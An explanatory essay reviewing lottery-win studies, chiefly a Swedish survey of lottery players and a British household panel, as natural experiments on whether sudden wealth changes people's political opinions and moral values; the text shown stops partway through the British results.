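# Lottery wins and sudden wealth as tests of whether human values stay stable

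## What a lottery win can show about a person's values

A lottery suddenly gives a few people a windfall, meaning a large gain that they did not earn or expect, and luck alone decides which ticket holders receive it. Since the 1970s social scientists have used this randomness to study how money affects people. They follow winners for years, compare them with similar players who won little or nothing, and look for differences in how the two groups work, spend, vote and think.

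Much of this research deals with practical matters, such as whether richer people work less or live longer. It also bears on a question of character, which is whether people who can suddenly do far more than before still want the same things. "Values" here means what a person holds to be right or worth having for its own sake, and "value stability" means that these stay the same when circumstances and options change. A big prize raises a person's capability, their power to bring about what they want, without changing their upbringing or schooling.

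The answer matters to people who want to raise human intelligence well above its present range. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online essay in favour of that idea, suggests that enhanced researchers might work out how to make advanced AI safe. It argues partly that humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and that modestly smarter people would probably keep them. That argument would be weaker if large gains in capability tended to change what people care about. Money is only one form of capability, but some people receive it at random.

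### Four things a prize might change

A windfall immediately changes a person's options, whatever their values. They can now afford a house, a year off or a lawsuit. Their behaviour may also change, including the hours they work, what they buy and whom they give money to. Their attitudes may change on matters where they now have a material stake, such as a tax on wealth. A change in options, behaviour or attitudes is weak evidence that the person's values have changed.

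The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, distinguishes attitudes from values in much the same way. Attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, while values hold across situations and serve as the standards by which people judge them. Schwartz adds that people rank their values, and that almost any action trades one off against another. This complicates the idea of stability, because a winner could keep all their values and still come to rank enjoyment above security. A lasting change in the ranking is a change of values, but a winner may also act differently under the same ranking because money is no longer short.

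A lottery win can change someone's behaviour a great deal without changing their values. For example, a nurse who works full-time night shifts to pay the rent, but has always wished she could spend evenings with her children, might drop to three days a week after a win so she can be home for dinner. A win can also change someone's values in a way that their bank statements wouldn't show. A man might give £50 a month to a food bank because he thinks he owes it to people worse off than himself. After a win, he might keep up the payment because he likes seeing his name on the donors' board, and no longer think he owes anybody anything.

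Opinions about policy can mislead in a similar way. A winner who turns against the wealth tax may have come to care less about equality, or may just have realized how much they would owe. To tell these apart, researchers also have to ask about issues where the winner has little or nothing to gain.

### Why chance helps

Richer and poorer people differ in many of their views. Researchers call such a difference a gradient, whatever its cause. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of Swedish lottery players' views on politics and morals, cites earlier findings that affluent people are less keen on redistribution, more likely to vote for right-wing parties and more favourable to free trade. These differences don't show that money changed anyone's mind. Rich people also had, on average, different parents and more education, either of which could have shaped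 both their incomes and their opinions. People's values may even affect their wealth, since someone who prizes wealth above leisure will tend to end up richer.

Wealthier people live longer, but this association can greatly overstate how much wealth itself improves health. In *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016) found no evidence that lottery wealth affected Swedish players' mortality. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one sixth as large as the association between wealth and mortality would suggest.

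A lottery draw picks winners regardless of their parents or schooling, so it separates wealth from the other things that normally come with it. This makes it a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside event assigns people to different conditions much as an experimenter would. Comparing winners with the general public would still be a mistake, because lottery players differ from other people and those who buy more tickets win more often. A valid comparison is between winners and other players who had the same chances.

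Researchers therefore begin by sorting players into groups. In Triss, a Swedish scratch-card lottery, some tickets send the holder to a television show to scratch another ticket worth between $7,000 and $700,000. Brännlund and colleagues grouped people who won the same type of prize in the same year under the same prize plan. Within each group, only luck determines how much each person wins. For Kombi, a monthly subscription lottery, they matched each large winner with non-winners of the same sex and year of birth who had bought the same number of tickets that month.

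Next comes a check on the draw. Within groups, facts on record from before the win should not predict the size of the prize. If they do, something has gone wrong with the grouping or the data. The researchers then measure the outcome they care about, often many years later, and ask whether people who won more differ from people in their own group who won less. In simplified form, they estimate this equation:

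outcome = α × prize + group average + earlier characteristics + everything else

The coefficient α is the average change in the outcome for each extra $100,000 won. "Everything else" covers all the unmeasured things that make people differ, from temperament to childhood. These would distort α in an ordinary comparison of rich and poor, but here luck keeps them unrelated to the prize. The same approach can be used for almost any outcome. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) applied it to how winners feel about their lives.

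The comparison group affects what a study can find. Everyone in a Triss group won something and went on television, so comparing its members measures the effect of the money but not any effect of having won at all.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose four people in the same group scratch their lottery tickets. Two win $10,000 and two win $110,000. Ten years later, they rate a statement from 1 to 5. The $10,000 winners answer 3 and 4, and the $110,000 winners answer 3 and 5. The averages are 3.5 and 4, so the estimated effect of an extra $100,000 is half a point. With only four people, this estimate is worthless because one person in a bad mood could reverse it, but it starts to be meaningful with several thousand.

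Because surveys use different scales, researchers usually convert points into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary between people. Men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.05 SD on height would be about 3.5 millimetres. On a five-point question with an SD of one point, the effect would be the same size if one person in twenty answered one point higher and the rest did not change their answers.

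Researchers also report the uncertainty in each estimate, usually as a confidence interval. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, and the method used to calculate it would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Two hypothetical studies might both estimate the effect of $100,000 on some moral attitude at 0.01 SD. One has a standard error of 0.015 and an interval from about −0.02 to 0.04, while the other has a standard error of 0.2 and an interval from about −0.4 to 0.4. Both intervals include zero, so neither effect is statistically significant. Only the first study is evidence that the attitude stayed stable, because the second is compatible with a large shift in either direction. Even a precise estimate near zero is an average, so some winners could in principle have become kinder while others became less kind.

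A lottery effect and a gradient need a common unit before they can be compared. Brännlund and colleagues convert the prize into yearly income by spreading it over 20 years. At 2 per cent interest, $100,000 provides about $6,000 a year. An effect of 0.03 SD per $100,000 then equals 0.05 SD per extra $10,000 of yearly income. If richer people in the population also score 0.05 SD higher per $10,000, money alone could account for the whole gradient. If the lottery effect is precisely estimated and close to zero, most of the gradient must come from something else.

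### Three predictions about winners

Many models in political economy assume that people favour the policies that benefit them. If so, winning should make people more opposed to taxes on wealth, and the effect should fade as they spend the money. Brännlund and colleagues also predict that a self-interested winner should want a lower tax on capital income and a higher one on wages, because winners tend to work less and receive more income from capital.

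One reason to doubt even the simple version is that a single vote almost never decides an election, so people lose practically nothing by holding opinions that would cost them money if they became policy. And if winners do change their minds about taxes, their values may not have changed, since someone who always voted for their own financial interest will vote differently once they are richer. The self-interest view threatens value stability only if it extends to morals. Robert Östling extended it that way in a 2009 model, in which people who come into money buy more of the things they had thought immoral and then relax their moral views to match. The model predicts that winners will become more permissive about conduct they can newly afford.

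**Early socialisation.** In a rival view, people form their political outlook while young and mostly keep it. Neundorf and Smets (2016), in *Political Socialisation and the Making of Citizens*, compare this to filling a bookshelf. People fill the shelf with experiences and other people's opinions during childhood and adolescence, and once it is full, a new book fits only if an old one comes out. Researchers have traditionally placed the "impressionable years" between 17 and 25, though some newer estimates start much earlier. In 1989, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested the idea using American election surveys. According to their abstract, reproduced in *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), susceptibility to attitude change drops steeply after early adulthood and stays low.

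More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) used an American survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds and the change lasts, their answers from neighbouring interviews should be more alike than those from the first and last. If their answers only vary around a settled view, the time between interviews should make no difference to how alike they are. Across 536 tests, the settled pattern fitted better in 71 per cent and lasting change in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. Views on gender, civil liberties and trust were among the most settled. Church attendance and socialising showed more lasting change, roughly as expected if behaviour changes more easily than values.

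This tradition predicts that a win at age 50 will not change a person's outlook, and that any change will occur mainly in young winners. How firmly it predicts this is debatable. Neundorf and Smets report that scholars still disagree about how long early views last, and some treat party loyalty as a judgment that people keep updating based on how well governments perform. Ordinary surveys do not settle the matter, since few respondents experience a shock as large as a lottery jackpot. Vaisey and Kiley themselves allow that settled attitudes could shift if circumstances changed enough.

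**Limitless desire.** The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made the most pessimistic prediction in *Suicide* (1897). He argued that an animal stops wanting food when it is full, but nothing in human nature fixes how much comfort is enough, so society has to set the limit. In his account, public opinion roughly limits the comfort each occupation should have, and people who accept their limit as fair can be content within it. When wealth grows suddenly, the old limits break down before new ones can form, and people want more than anything could satisfy. Durkheim called this condition anomie. As evidence, he pointed to countries where suicides rose during good times, such as Italy, where they increased by 36 per cent between 1871 and 1877 as trade and industry expanded.

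These figures are a poor guide to lottery winners because much else was happening in Italy and Durkheim's main argument concerns whole societies whose rules have broken down. When one household wins a lottery, public opinion about how rich people should live remains in place, and the winner can adopt it. But Durkheim also wrote that wealth "deceives us into believing that we depend on ourselves only", and that the fewer limits people feel, the less they can bear those that remain. That could apply to a single winner, and Larsson (2011) draws on the theory in this way in *Becoming a Winner but Staying the Same*. Deflem (1989) explains in *From Anomie to Anomia and Anomic Depression* that later researchers called the individual's state of mind "anomia" to distinguish it from the social condition, and studies of winners can measure only the state of mind.

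If Durkheim was right about individuals, lottery winners should want more after each purchase, grow less satisfied and resent ordinary restraints. Buying a bigger house would not be enough to show this, because the desire may predate the win. A nurse who buys a house with a garden, for example, may have wanted one for twenty years.

### Limits of lottery studies

Lottery players are not representative of the general population. *Why the Poor Play the Lottery*, by Beckert and Lutter, starts from the observation that poorer and less educated people spend more on tickets. The Swedish players whom Brännlund and colleagues studied were less likely to have a degree than others of their age and sex, though their incomes were slightly higher. Players of the Kombi lottery also lean left, as one would expect, since the Social Democratic Party owns the company that runs it. These differences don't invalidate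 comparisons between players, but people who never buy a ticket might not react in the same way.

Surveys add another problem, because winners choose whether to answer. Philip Brickman and colleagues' famous 1978 American study of winners' happiness included only 22 winners. The World Database of Happiness, in its *Correlational findings*, puts non-response at 48 per cent among the winners and 56 per cent in the comparison group. Larsson received 420 usable answers from 733 winners, which is 57 per cent, although the paper gives the rate as 77.3 per cent. If the people whom money changed for the worse don't reply, the remaining answers will make winners seem more stable than they are. The Swedish attitude survey reduced this risk by not mentioning lotteries in the invitation letter, and the researchers checked that the size of a prize did not predict who replied.

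People may also treat lottery money differently from other money. *Pennies from heaven?*, an interview study in the *British Journal of Sociology*, found that winners set their prizes aside for particular purposes to avoid the dangers they associate with a win. Someone who has heard stories about ruined winners may take care to stay the same, while an entrepreneur whose shares soar may feel no need to. Brännlund and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that Swedish winners spend their prizes over decades, and that married winners keep most of the money for themselves and cut back their own work more than their spouses do. This suggests that they regard the money as theirs. The researchers still accept that an equal gain from rising house or share prices could have a different effect.

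## Random prizes in Sweden: politics, beliefs and moral views

The most direct evidence on whether money changes people's values comes from Sweden, where Brännlund and colleagues asked several thousand lottery players about taxes, politics, luck and morals. Before seeing the data, they registered a plan that named seven main outcomes and explained how they would analyse them. The plan matters because researchers with dozens of answers to choose from can nearly always find something that differs between two groups. Brännlund and colleagues also ran many analyses outside the plan, which they label "post hoc". These can help explain a finding, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers chose them after the plan was fixed.

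"Pocketbook Politics" came out as a working paper in August 2024. In March 2026 the website of Lindqvist, one of its six authors, listed it as conditionally accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, so the final version may differ slightly.

### The lotteries and the survey

The data come from four lotteries. Some Triss winners scratch for a lump sum on television. Others scratch two tickets, one for the size of a monthly payment ($1,400 to $7,000) and one for how long it lasts (10 to 50 years). The researchers converted these payments into a single sum at 2 per cent interest. In Kombi, they studied prizes above 1 million kronor (about $145,000). The fourth lottery was run through bank savings accounts that paid interest and entered their holders in prize draws. The researchers used it to study voting but left it out of the attitude survey because most of its big prizes dated from the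 1980s and 1990s.

For each outcome they estimated the equation set out earlier, with the prize in units of $100,000. They included earlier characteristics, such as age, sex, income and education in the year before the draw, only to make the estimate more precise. They assumed that the fifth $100,000 has the same effect as the first.

In the autumn of 2016, Statistics Sweden posted the questionnaire to 4,820 people, along with a small gift card. For each big Kombi winner, the mailing included four matched players who had not won. The agency received 3,362 responses (69 per cent), including 111 from people who answered a shorter version by telephone. The draws had taken place 5 to 22 years earlier. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, and only six people visited the web page that explained how the agency had picked recipients.

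Most respondents had won modest amounts or nothing. The 662 prizes above $100,000 account for 99 per cent of the variation in prize size, so the results depend almost entirely on them. Only eight prizes were above $1 million. These sums can change how someone lives without making them extremely rich. Brännlund and colleagues point out that a $400,000 prize, spread over 20 years, roughly matches the difference in take-home pay between a Swedish doctor and a nurse.

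### Winners turned against taxes on wealth

The table gives the seven main results. The researchers scaled every outcome so that a higher score is either more right-wing or more convenient for someone with money.

| Outcome | A higher score means the person... | Effect of $100,000 (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital taxation | wants lower taxes on wealth, property, inheritance and capital income | 0.044 | 0.016 |
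| Capital versus labour | wants a higher tax on wages relative to capital income | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Public versus private | wants a smaller public sector and more private provision | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Redistribution | is less keen on redistribution | −0.001 | 0.016 |
| Left-right placement | places themselves further to the right | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Belief in hard work | thinks success depends on hard work more than on luck and connections | −0.028 | 0.018 |
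| Moral values | has moral views that suit a richer person better | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Only the effect on capital taxation is statistically significant. Even if money changed nothing, seven independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 30 per cent of the time, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The capital-tax result remained significant, with a p-value of 0.023.

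The effect is small. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft, reports that supporters of left-wing and right-wing parties differ by 0.99 SD on the same index. Winning $100,000 therefore moves the average person by less than a twentieth of that gap. The result also depends on the largest prizes. When the researchers excluded prizes above 4 million kronor (about $580,000), a check they had planned in advance, the estimate fell to 0.032 with a standard error of 0.023, which is not significant.

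Sweden abolished its taxes on wealth, inheritance and property between 2005 and 2008, and the questionnaire included proposals to bring them back. In a post hoc breakdown by type of tax, each $100,000 won reduced support for reintroducing the wealth tax by 0.057 SD, the inheritance tax by 0.036 SD and the property tax by 0.030 SD. It had no clear effect on opinions about the tax on capital income. Only the wealth-tax result remains statistically significant after correction for testing all 21 policy proposals in the questionnaire.

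Winners object to a wealth tax but not to a tax on the income from their wealth, perhaps because the wealth tax would cost them more. Among people who won lump sums, a $100,000 prize raised registered net wealth by about $53,500 and yearly capital income by about $1,100. Under the old rules, the wealth tax could take up to $803 a year from such a winner, while the tax on the extra capital income comes to about $343. Only wealth above 1.5 million kronor was subject to the wealth tax, so winners with few other assets would have paid nothing. The wealth tax may also have been easier to notice, because people paid it once a year, whereas employers usually deduct income tax before workers see the money. The researchers add that people may resent a tax on something they already own more than a tax on money still to come.

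Winners' opposition to the inheritance tax doesn't quite fit a narrow idea of self-interest, because their heirs would be the ones paying it. Their opposition makes sense if they care about what they leave to their children, but they may well have cared about that before they had much to leave.

One of the 21 proposals was to reduce income differences in society. Each $100,000 won lowered support for it by an estimated 0.021 SD, with a standard error of 0.017, which is compatible with no change or a modest decline. The broader redistribution index barely changed, but it also covers support for rural areas, equality between women and men, and a six-hour working day.

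The result on hard work is more surprising. Winning a lottery is an obvious reason to think that luck matters, but winners also have a motive to believe that people generally earn their success, because that belief makes it more comfortable to be rich. Researchers call this motivated reasoning. The Swedish winners leaned slightly towards luck. That result is not significant, but the confidence interval rules out all but a tiny shift towards hard work.

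### A theory of self-serving morals

The moral questions were there to test the model of self-serving morals mentioned earlier. Östling (2009), in *Economic Influences on Moral Values*, starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when they act against their own beliefs. They can reduce it by behaving better, or by deciding that what they do isn't so bad. In Östling's model, a consumer makes both choices at once: how much of each good to consume (x) and how immoral to consider it (m). The consumer starts with an original moral view, written here as μ, and tries to make this total as large as possible:

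u(x) − Σ [d(m, x) + κ(μ − m)²]

The first term, u(x), is the ordinary satisfaction from consuming things. The second, d, is dissonance, which grows the more people do something and the more wrong they think it is. The last term is the effort of self-deception, which grows as people move away from their original view, and κ sets how hard it is to deceive oneself. The sum covers all goods.

Suppose a driver originally rates the wrongness of speeding at 5. For simplicity, let dissonance equal his wrongness score times the number of times he speeds each week, and let κ equal 1. If he speeds twice a week, he does best by lowering his score to 4. If he then wins some money, buys a faster car and speeds four times a week, his best score is 3. His view softens because he speeds more often and a milder view is easier to live with, not because anyone has given him an argument for speeding.

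The direction of the change depends on whether money makes people more or less likely to do the thing they are judging. Östling argued that richer people are more likely to speed, drive drunk, evade taxes, pay workers in cash and pay for sex, but less likely to cheat on benefits or dodge fares, because the small savings matter less to them. A windfall should therefore make people more lenient about speeding and stricter about fare-dodging.

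Östling first checked this against the World Values Survey, in which about 101,000 people in 70 countries said what they considered justifiable. People with higher incomes were mostly more lenient about things that money makes easier, and less lenient about benefit fraud. The differences were small. On prostitution, the highest income bracket was about 0.6 points more lenient than the lowest on a ten-point scale. Östling acknowledged that other differences between rich and poor could explain these results, and that the ideal test would measure people's morals before and after an outside change in their income.

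The Swedish lotteries supply the outside change, though the survey measured morals only afterwards. The questionnaire, which Brännlund and colleagues translate in their 2023 draft, asked how far people could defend seven kinds of behaviour, from 0 (never) to 10 (always):

- collecting sickness benefit without being sick
- riding a bus, train or subway without paying
- avoiding tax that one legally owes
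- buying services on the black market
- paying for sex
- driving while drunk
- speeding

The researchers reversed the scores for sickness benefit and fares, so a higher total always means a change in the direction Östling predicted. The estimate was 0.005 SD per $100,000, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.024 to 0.034. The theory therefore failed its first good test, at least for effects larger than about a thirtieth of an SD per $100,000.

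Because two of the items are reversed, the total does not measure overall moral laxity. If winners had become more lenient about everything, the five ordinary items would have raised the total while the two reversed ones lowered it. Such cancelling is unlikely, since a post hoc analysis of the separate questions found nearly all the estimates close to zero.

A harder problem is that, in Östling's theory, money changes moral views by changing behaviour, and Brännlund and colleagues do not report whether winners sped more or paid for sex more often. If winners did neither, they had nothing to rationalise. The result would still mean that the money barely changed these views, but it would not show that people's morals can withstand temptation. The questions also deal almost entirely with breaking rules, and do not cover what people think they owe to strangers or what they consider worth doing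 with a life.

One awkward result is that the moral index rose by 0.037 SD per $100,000 (standard error 0.022) among people who won between 2005 and 2011, but fell by 0.021 SD among those who won between 1994 and 2004. The difference is just significant (p = 0.043), and it is what one would expect if winners became more permissive at first and then stricter again as the money ran out. But it is one of 35 planned subgroup comparisons, of which four were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. A survey taken a year or two after the draw would be a much better test of this explanation.

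### Opinions that fade with the money

The same comparison suggests that the effect on tax opinions also faded. Winning $100,000 moved the capital-tax index by 0.016 SD among the earlier winners and 0.068 SD among the later ones. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers estimated the effect separately for each lottery group and fitted a line to the estimates by time since the win. The line implies an effect of 0.108 SD (standard error 0.041) immediately after a win, about two and a half times the overall average. Its downward slope is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.088).

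Winners' registered wealth fell in a similar way. Ten years after a win, about 20 per cent of the prize remained in Sweden's wealth register, and a straight line through the yearly figures reaches zero after about 20 years. The register understates what winners had left because it excludes cars, paintings and many home improvements, but it roughly covers the wealth a new wealth tax would apply to.

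Brännlund and colleagues then tested a simple model in which people's opinions depend on how much taxable wealth they have now, and not on how much they once won. They assumed that 5 per cent of the original prize disappears from view each year, and replaced each prize with:

remaining prize = original prize × max(0, 1 − 0.05t)

where t is the number of years since the win. Someone who won $100,000 in 2006 counts as having $50,000 left in 2016, and someone who won in 1994 has nothing left. With this adjustment, each remaining $100,000 moves the capital-tax index by 0.113 SD, very close to the 0.108 that the trend line gives for a fresh win.

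The match is neat, but the researchers say it could be a coincidence. The 5 per cent rule is a rough assumption. They surveyed everyone in the same year, so recent and early winners are different people who won under different circumstances. Opinions might also drift back after any big event, whether or not the money lasts. Separating these explanations would require following the same winners over time and comparing those who kept their money with those who spent it.

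If the fading is real, it suggests that winners' values stayed stable. Winners who had come to believe that the state has no right to tax fortunes would presumably still believe it after spending their own, while those who just didn't want to pay the tax would lose interest in the issue once the money was gone.

### How winners compare with the rich

The effects of a one-off prize look small partly because $100,000 spread over a lifetime adds little to yearly income. Converting the prize to yearly income, as described earlier, allows a fairer comparison with people on higher incomes. The researchers' exact figure corresponds to 20 equal yearly payments at 2 per cent interest, with the first made immediately. A stream of $1 payments on those terms costs about $16.68 today, so $100,000 buys about $5,996 a year. Multiplying an effect by 10,000 ÷ 5,996, or about 1.67, gives the effect per $10,000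 of yearly income. The capital-tax effect of 0.044 then becomes 0.073.

The next table compares these converted effects with the gradients for an extra $10,000 of household income. The researchers estimated the gradients among people who had won less than $20,000, adjusting for age and sex. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | Lottery effect per $10,000 a year | Income gradient per $10,000 a year | p-value for the difference |
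|---|---|---|---|
| Capital taxation | 0.073 (0.026) | 0.035 (0.009) | 0.169 |
| Capital versus labour | 0.010 (0.025) | 0.042 (0.009) | 0.213 |
| Public versus private | 0.016 (0.028) | 0.038 (0.009) | 0.457 |
| Redistribution | −0.002 (0.027) | 0.062 (0.009) | 0.021 |
| Left-right placement | 0.037 (0.025) | 0.056 (0.009) | 0.458 |
| Belief in hard work | −0.047 (0.029) | 0.042 (0.009) | 0.003 |
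| Moral values | 0.008 (0.025) | 0.013 (0.009) | 0.873 |

Money could explain all of the difference between richer and poorer people's views on capital taxes, but probably not all of the difference in their views on redistribution and hard work. Richer Swedes are more likely to say that hard work brings success, but winning money does not make people more likely to say so. Perhaps people who already believed in hard work earned more, or people who had worked their way up came to believe in it through their own experience.

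The comparison is less helpful for the other outcomes. For left-right placement, the lottery estimate is compatible with both no effect and the full gradient. For moral values, there is hardly any gradient to explain, because richer and poorer players gave nearly the same answers.

Wealth might be a fairer benchmark than income, since a prize is a form of wealth. In a post hoc comparison, the 2023 draft adjusts the lottery estimates for money already spent, and the wealth gradients for how much households' wealth had probably grown since the last register. After these adjustments, none of the seven lottery effects differs significantly from its wealth gradient, including the one for redistribution (0.008 against 0.067, p = 0.138), mostly because the adjusted lottery estimates are imprecise. Still, the claim that money does not drive opinions on redistribution depends on whether the lottery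 effect is compared with the income gradient or the wealth gradient.

### Trust, fate and elections

The questionnaire also asked whether most people can be trusted, whether people have free will, whether fate has already decided the future and whether life is too random to predict. In post hoc analyses, lottery wins did not noticeably change any of these beliefs. The effect of $100,000 was −0.008 SD on trust (standard error 0.016), 0.000 on free will (0.018), 0.013 on fate (0.016) and −0.016 on unpredictability (0.015).

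The researchers also asked whether money is indispensable for happiness. This is closer to a question about values, and it bears on Durkheim's fear that sudden wealth makes people want ever more of it. The estimated effect was 0.011 SD, with a standard error of 0.017. The researchers had combined this question with two others, on trust and on whether people can succeed without help, to form an index like the one in a study of Argentine squatters who received land titles. The Swedish study did not find the effect on such beliefs that the Argentine study had found.

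Voting is a behaviour, so it reveals less about values, but the evidence on it is unusually good. The researchers measured turnout from official electoral rolls instead of relying on winners' own accounts. This part of the study had its own registered plan and covered far more people, including about 336,000 players for national elections.

Winning $100,000 raised turnout in national elections by 0.10 percentage points (standard error 0.24) and lowered it in elections to the European Parliament by 0.63 points (standard error 0.43). Neither effect is statistically significant. In the general population, turnout in national elections rises from about 65 per cent among the poorest to 95 per cent among the richest. The lottery results rule out an effect a quarter as large as that gradient in national elections, or a tenth as large in European elections.

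Winners were also no more likely to stand for political office. A $100,000 prize changed the chance of standing by −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.10), from a base of about 2 per cent, even though people at the top of the income distribution are nearly six times as likely to stand as those at the bottom. The winners' children were no more likely than others to vote or stand when they grew up. In the analysis of children, family size predicted the size of the prize, which should not happen in a fair comparison, so the researchers left out families with four or more children, as their plan allowed.

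Other studies broadly agree that money has little effect on whether people vote. Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, found that winning the lottery in Norway raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, a small share of the gap between rich and poor. In Sweden, *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025) compared identical twins with different amounts of wealth and detected no effect on voting. An American experiment with monthly cash payments, described in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, also found no effect on political participation.

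### Changed interests or a wider shift to the right?

The Swedish results could mean that winners kept their values and changed their minds only about taxes that would now cost them money, or that they moved a little to the right on many issues and the survey was too small to detect the shift.

Brännlund and colleagues tested post hoc for a wider shift in political opinions. People who oppose the wealth tax also tend to hold certain other opinions, such as favouring privatisation. If winners turn against the tax and then adjust their other opinions to fit, each opinion should shift in proportion to its correlation with opposition to the tax. The researchers measured these correlations among small-prize winners, used them to predict how a large prize would change support for each of the other 20 proposals, and compared the predictions with the estimated effects.

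The two had a correlation of 0.64 (p = 0.003). But some of the 20 proposals concerned other taxes on capital, in which winners have a direct stake. Without these, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer significant (p = 0.147).

Support for a six-hour working day broke the pattern significantly. Its supporters tend to be on the left, so a shift to the right should have made winners less keen on it, but their support rose by 0.023 SD per $100,000 (standard error 0.016). Winners also worked less, and people who have come to enjoy a shorter day may well approve of the idea. Large-prize winners were also slightly less keen on shrinking the public sector, the opposite of what the test predicted, though that difference could easily be chance. Brännlund and colleagues suggest that people with more money and time might want more parks and theatres.

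Party support offers some evidence for the wider shift. In another post hoc analysis, winning $100,000 raised support for the four conventional right-wing parties by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.048) and lowered support for the left by 1.1 points (not significant). The difference between these two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.055). More detailed figures in the 2023 draft show that most of the gain went to the small Centre Party and very little to the Moderates, the largest party of the conventional right. Earlier American and British studies also found that some winners moved towards the right.

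Where people placed themselves on the left-right scale is harder to interpret. The main estimate of 0.022 is not significant. As a planned check, the researchers gave extra weight to people who had answered by telephone, since they might resemble those who never answered. The estimate rose to 0.070 and became significant. But each telephone respondent now counted more than 14 times, and removing the largest winner among them lowered the estimate to 0.052. The check gives reason to worry about the missing answers, but it does not reliably measure how far winners moved.

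The survey could easily have missed a real shift. Most of the predicted changes were around 0.01 SD per $100,000, while the standard errors were around 0.016. Detecting an effect that small 80 per cent of the time would have required roughly 20 times as much data. The researchers accept that a broader change may have occurred.

The first reading nevertheless fits more of the results. Winners' opinions changed most on the tax that would cost them most, and seem to have changed back as the money dwindled. Where their new way of life conflicted with right-wing ideology, as with the shorter working day, their opinions matched their way of life. They did not become more convinced that people earn their success, though that would have been a convenient belief for the newly rich. Winners may also have moved slightly to the right, but that would not show that their values had changed, since people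 can revise their policy opinions to make them consistent with one another.

In the 2023 draft, the moral index has a correlation of only 0.16 with the capital-tax index. If winners had adjusted their morals merely to fit their new opinions on tax, the expected change in the moral index would be 0.16 × 0.044, or about 0.007 SD. A change that small would hardly matter at this level of wealth, and the survey could not distinguish it from zero.

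Money might also affect how much weight people give to their values, without changing the values themselves. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) argue that as voters' incomes rise, they give more weight to their values and less to their material interests. They find that rich Americans with liberal moral views are considerably more likely to vote against their own economic interests than poor Americans with conservative ones. A Swedish winner could therefore dislike the wealth tax more than before and still be more willing to vote for a party that wants it. The questionnaire asked people what they thought of each proposal, but not which proposals they would give up to get others.

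The results provide little evidence on whether people's outlook becomes fixed early in life. If it does, younger winners should have changed more. The effect on capital taxes was 0.050 SD for people who won before the age of 51 and 0.033 for those who won later, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and a cut-off at 51 is a poor test of a theory about teenagers and people in their early twenties. Brännlund and colleagues also compared Swedish twins and found that the link between money and political opinions was much weaker within pairs than in the population, which suggests that genes and upbringing account for part of it. Among identical twins, however, the richer one still tended to be more opposed to taxes on capital.

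## Surveys in Britain and the United States: party, taxes and personality

The Swedish survey could compare winners with other players, but not with their earlier selves. In Britain, interviewers asked the same people the same political questions every year. In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) used those answers to follow winners over time and concluded that it does. Their estimate is far larger than any from Sweden or the United States.

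### The British household panel

The British Household Panel Survey began in 1991 with a random sample of households and has covered more than 25,000 adults. Each year interviewers asked which party people felt closest to and how strongly they supported it. From 1997 they also asked how much people had won in total on the football pools, the National Lottery or other gambling. Powdthavee and Oswald turned the answers about party support into a seven-point scale, from 1 for a very strong Labour supporter to 7 for a very strong Conservative.

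Their main analysis covers 8,984 wins by 4,217 people, counting everything a person won in a year as one win. The average win was £223, only 541 were £500 or more, and the largest was about £185,000.

The survey did not record who had bought tickets, so Powdthavee and Oswald couldn't tell an unlucky player from someone who never played. They therefore kept only the years in which a person won something and compared each person's winning years with one another, so anyone who won in only one year adds nothing to the estimate. Suppose a man won £10 in 1999 and £2,000 in 2003. The researchers tested whether such a person was more Conservative in 2003 than in 1999, after allowing for changes in his income, job, health and marriage, and for the general political drift between those years. This compares years with bigger and smaller wins, although they describe it as comparing people before and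 after a windfall.

In simplified form, the equation is:

party support = β × ln(prize) + the person's usual position + current circumstances + everything else

The prize enters as a natural logarithm, so β measures the effect of multiplying the prize by a given factor. The estimate was 0.021 (standard error 0.008), which means a win ten times as large is associated with a shift of about 0.05 points towards the Conservatives. When the researchers sorted wins into bands, people were 0.135 points more Conservative in years when they won at least £500 than in years when they won less than £100 (standard error 0.046). Wins between £100 and £499 had no clear effect.

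The raw percentages show the same pattern. Among people who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, 13 per cent of those without a win switched to them, compared with nearly 18 per cent of those who won £500 or more, though the second figure is based on only 354 cases. On the question of how people would vote tomorrow, a win of £500 or more raised the chance of choosing the Conservatives over Labour by 2.7 percentage points, but this result was not statistically significant (standard error 1.6).

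Nearly all of the shift occurred among men: β was 0.032 for men (standard error 0.010) and 0.003 for women (0.013). Powdthavee and Oswald suggest that women may care more about public services, and cite a 2001 election survey in which men's main concern was low taxes and women's was the National Health Service. Men also won more often and won about £150 more on average. But the two estimates are only about 1.8 standard errors apart, so the difference could be due to chance.

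### Fairness and personality

Beliefs about fairness are closer to values than party support is. The panel asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that ordinary people get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Powdthavee and Oswald found that bigger winners agreed slightly more, by about 0.04 points for a tenfold larger win. The difference was statistically significant for men but not quite for the whole sample.

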